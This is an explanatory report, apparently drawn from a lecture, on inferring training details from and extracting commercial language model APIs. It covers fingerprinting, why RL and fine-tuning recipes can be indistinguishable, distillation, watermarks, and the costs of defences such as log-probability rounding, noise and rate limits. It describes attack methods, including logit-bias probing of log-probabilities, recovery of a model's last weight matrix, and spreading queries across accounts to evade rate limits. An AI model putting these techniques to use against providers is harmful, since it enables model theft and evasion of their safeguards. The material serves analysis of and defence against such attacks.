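A commercial model may differ from every available reference model in several ways at once, such as size, data, architecture and fine-tuning, and an outsider cannot check which of these differences matters. A rival company would be better placed than an academic group because it could also use its own unreleased models as references.

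The ideal reference model is the target itself. Fingerprinting methods try to identify which known model a service is running, which Ellis and colleagues distinguish from recovering the properties of an unfamiliar model. If a company is secretly using an open model, identifying it gives an investigator everything the model's developer has published about it. Finlayson recalls that in September 2024 a user alleged that the hosted version of Reflection 70B, advertised as a new open model, was passing requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even if the allegation was correct, it revealed nothing new about how Anthropic trained Claude.

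### Two recipes with the same outputs

Some questions about training have no answer in the outputs, however many queries an attacker sends. Suppose a base model answers a question politely half the time and bluntly half the time. Developer A uses reinforcement learning, in which each answer y receives a reward r(y). A penalty of strength β keeps the model close to the base. The best solution gives each answer the probability

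p(y) = base(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where base(y) is its probability in the base model and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If polite answers earn a reward of 1, blunt answers earn 0 and β is 0.5, the polite answer has a weight of 0.5 × e², or 3.69, and the blunt one has a weight of 0.5. The trained model is therefore polite 88.1% of the time.

Developer B uses no rewards. B fine-tunes the same base model on written examples, 88.1% of which are polite, until the model reproduces that proportion. The two models now have identical output probabilities for this question. An outsider who wants to compare the two explanations can use Bayes' rule:

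P(A | answers) / P(B | answers) = P(A) / P(B) × P(answers | A) / P(answers | B)

The last fraction is always 1, because any set of answers is as likely under one recipe as under the other. If A and B seemed equally likely before the first query, they will still seem equally likely after a billion queries. Only other information, such as a statement by the developer, can change the odds.

The outsider could not recover the reward even after learning that the developer used reinforcement learning. Only the ratio of the reward to β appears in the formula, so a reward of 4 with β = 2 gives exactly the same model as a reward of 1 with β = 0.5.

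Real recipes seldom produce exactly the same probabilities for every prompt. If B's model were polite 88.0% of the time instead of 88.1%, the difference would be twice the typical sampling error after about 420,000 answers. But to know which recipe produces which figure, the outsider would also need several reference models trained with each recipe, because retraining with a different random seed could also change the result by 0.1 points.

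Finlayson points out that two models with similar data and architectures can behave identically even if neither developer copied the other. The lecture lists telling fine-tuning apart from distillation as an open problem, particularly when the investigator can't access the suspected base model.

### Settings not recovered from any production generative model

None of the cases recovers any of the following from a commercial text or image generator:

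- The learning rate, which the experiments on digit classifiers did not test either.
- The batch size, which was hard to infer even from digit classifiers.
- The optimiser, which researchers have inferred only for small classifiers and from a short list of options.
- The schedule, meaning changes in the learning rate or data during training.
- The reward design, including what the developer rewarded and how strongly.

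A limited search found no counterexample. Finlayson describes optimiser inference as "not yet researched", even for models with open weights. This agrees with the large language model cases here, but it is too broad if it includes small classifiers, because Oh and colleagues, and later Li, Yu and colleagues, inferred a classifier's optimiser from its answers.

The lecture suggests a way to start with Muon, a recent optimiser. If M is the gradient matrix, Muon changes the weights in proportion to

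M(MᵀM)^(−1/2)

This calculation sets all of the update's singular values to 1, so that no direction dominates. Finlayson suggests that students look for models whose weight matrices have unusually uniform singular values, but no experiment has tested this idea yet.

Even if the test worked on open weights, it would be difficult to use through an API. The 2024 attack recovers the last matrix only up to an unknown transformation, which can change the singular values. For example, a matrix with singular values of 1 and 1 could become one with values of 1 and 10. Carlini and colleagues show that an attacker could in principle narrow the unknown transformation to rotations and reflections, which leave singular values unchanged, but they have no efficient algorithm for this. The attacker would also learn only about the last layer, and the developer might have used Muon on the others.

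### Copying behaviour without the recipe

A competitor can copy a model's abilities without solving any of these problems, because distillation uses the target's answer to each query as a training example for the copy. In attribute inference, the target's answers never include the correct label, such as "trained with Adam", so the attacker needs reference models to interpret them.

Someone can copy a model with knowledge that would not be enough to infer how it was trained. Oliynyk and colleagues classify attacks on image classifiers by the pictures the attacker has. Some attackers use pictures like the target's own data, some use pictures from the same field or an unrelated one, and others use no real pictures. Many attacks work with labels alone.

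The copier can use any optimiser, learning rate and architecture that work for the copy, and using the target's settings might even be a mistake if the copy is much smaller than the target.

Some providers add a watermark to their models' text, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Finlayson cites a 2024 study which found that a teacher's watermark can appear in the output of a student distilled from its text. The watermark could help show whose answers the student's developer used, but not which optimiser either model's developer chose. Anthropic says that Claude's text carries a watermark, although text from some models might lack it if the customer changes the temperature or nucleus threshold.

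### What restrictions cost ordinary users

Rounding log-probabilities barely affects customers and stops an attack that biases a rare token and measures the change in the top token's log-probability. If the rare token has a probability of one in 100,000, a bias of −1 changes the top token's log-probability by only 0.0000063. Rounding to four decimal places hides this change, but a customer checking whether the model is 60% or 90% sure would notice no difference. Rounding protects much less when the API returns five log-probabilities and allows a large bias, because the attacker can raise the rare token into the visible list. A model that computes in BF16 usually rounds its logits more coarsely than four decimals anyway.

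Random noise affects customers more than attackers with large budgets. An attacker who pays for 100 queries can average the answers and reduce independent noise to a tenth, while a customer who sends one request receives the full error. A provider could prevent this averaging by adding the same noise every time a prompt is repeated, but each answer would still be less accurate for the customer.

A rate limit is a good defence against the attacks that need the most queries. NightVision's median attack needs 10 billion one-token answers, which would take about 19 years at 1,000 requests a minute, and few customers need that many. But the same limit would not stop someone from extracting a book with 480 requests. An attacker can also spread requests over many accounts. Carlini and colleagues point out that to enforce a limit per prompt across accounts, the provider must keep a shared record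 of all customers' queries, which creates a privacy risk.

Storing requests could help a provider look for suspicious patterns, but it can also exclude some customers. Anthropic keeps data from Claude Fable 5.1 for 30 days and, without special authorisation, does not offer the model to organisations that require immediate deletion. Carlini and colleagues caution that attackers have often evaded systems designed to detect malicious queries.

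Removing an option entirely affects everyone who uses it. Developers use a logit bias to constrain a model's output, and researchers have used it to imitate fine-tuning without changing the weights. They also use log-probabilities to judge how confident a model is. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a developer describes almost a year of unreliable access to them across Google's services. Another user, in *Get logprobs at output token level*, reached a daily limit after three requests. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports that Google's newer Interactions API lacked the log-probability settings of the older one. These threads show how losing the option affects applications, though none gives security as the reason.

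Withholding log-probabilities also hinders independent auditors, because it makes it harder or impossible to detect a silent change of model, check a model's signature or test for a teacher. For a classroom debate on regulation, Finlayson suggests a law that would require APIs to provide log-probabilities. Other suggestions in the lecture include depositing weights with a neutral third party and making companies disclose the broad categories of their training data. The third party could give auditors access to a model's weights under a confidentiality agreement, without giving every customer the outputs needed to reconstruct the weights.
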